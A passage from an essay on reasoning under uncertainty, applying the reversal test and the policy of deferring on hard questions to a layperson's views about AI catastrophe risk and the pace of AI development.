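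The test fits opinions about the speed of AI development quite well. If the schoolteacher opposes slowing it down, she can ask whether she would like it to go faster. If she wouldn't, she should have some reason to think the present speed is about right, since nobody chose it with humanity's survival in mind. She might reasonably answer that any sudden change of speed would cause trouble. The same test applies to her sister, who opposes speeding AI up.

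The test fits credences badly. Suppose the schoolteacher refuses to raise her 10% after a frightening talk and refuses to lower it after a reassuring one. By the test's standard, she seems to think that 10% happens to be perfect. But a credence is supposed to be a person's best estimate, so anyone who has one thinks that both higher and lower figures would be worse. If she expects the next piece of honest evidence to raise her credence on balance, she should raise it now. Someone who thinks a talk has an even chance of moving her from 10% to 15% must also think it has an even chance of moving her to 5%.

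So she can use the reversal test to check whether she favours the present speed of AI only because it is the present speed. The test doesn't show whether she overestimates or underestimates the danger, and it doesn't work on a choice between fallbacks, because they don't lie along a scale.

### When refusal becomes a habit

People who object to Alexander's policy often accept it for ancient history but worry that it will spread to other subjects. A person who learns to distrust her judgement in one hard subject may start to distrust it in every subject that looks hard. She then stops practising, and because she never commits to an answer, she never finds out which of her judgements were sound. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, makes the related objection that Huemer values critical thinking only for how reliably it leads to true beliefs. Vaidya thinks that part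 of its value lies in forming a critical identity, which people can't get by adopting other people's conclusions.

Alexander also has reservations. He thinks that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, following an argument to its conclusion is the wrong strategy, or at least that it should be the last skill a person learns, after all those that help her tell which ideas are correct. The weaker version allows that some people could eventually learn to do it well. He admires doctors who ignore an exciting new study until others have repeated it and specialist bodies have reviewed the results. Those doctors can wait because other people are checking the evidence. AI catastrophe has no repeated trials to review, so a layperson who waits for that kind of verdict may wait indefinitely.

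The policy also works only if some people don't follow it. If everyone who found the question hard declined to judge it, nobody at the end of Hardwig's chains of trust would have assessed the arguments, and a survey of AI researchers would only collect their fallbacks. Researchers who have never looked at the arguments therefore have a reason to do so, though this doesn't give people outside the field a reason to study machine learning.

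She can still practise judgement on parts of the subject where she can check her answers. When she sees a headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe, she can guess whether the researchers meant human extinction or \$100 billion in damage, and then look it up.
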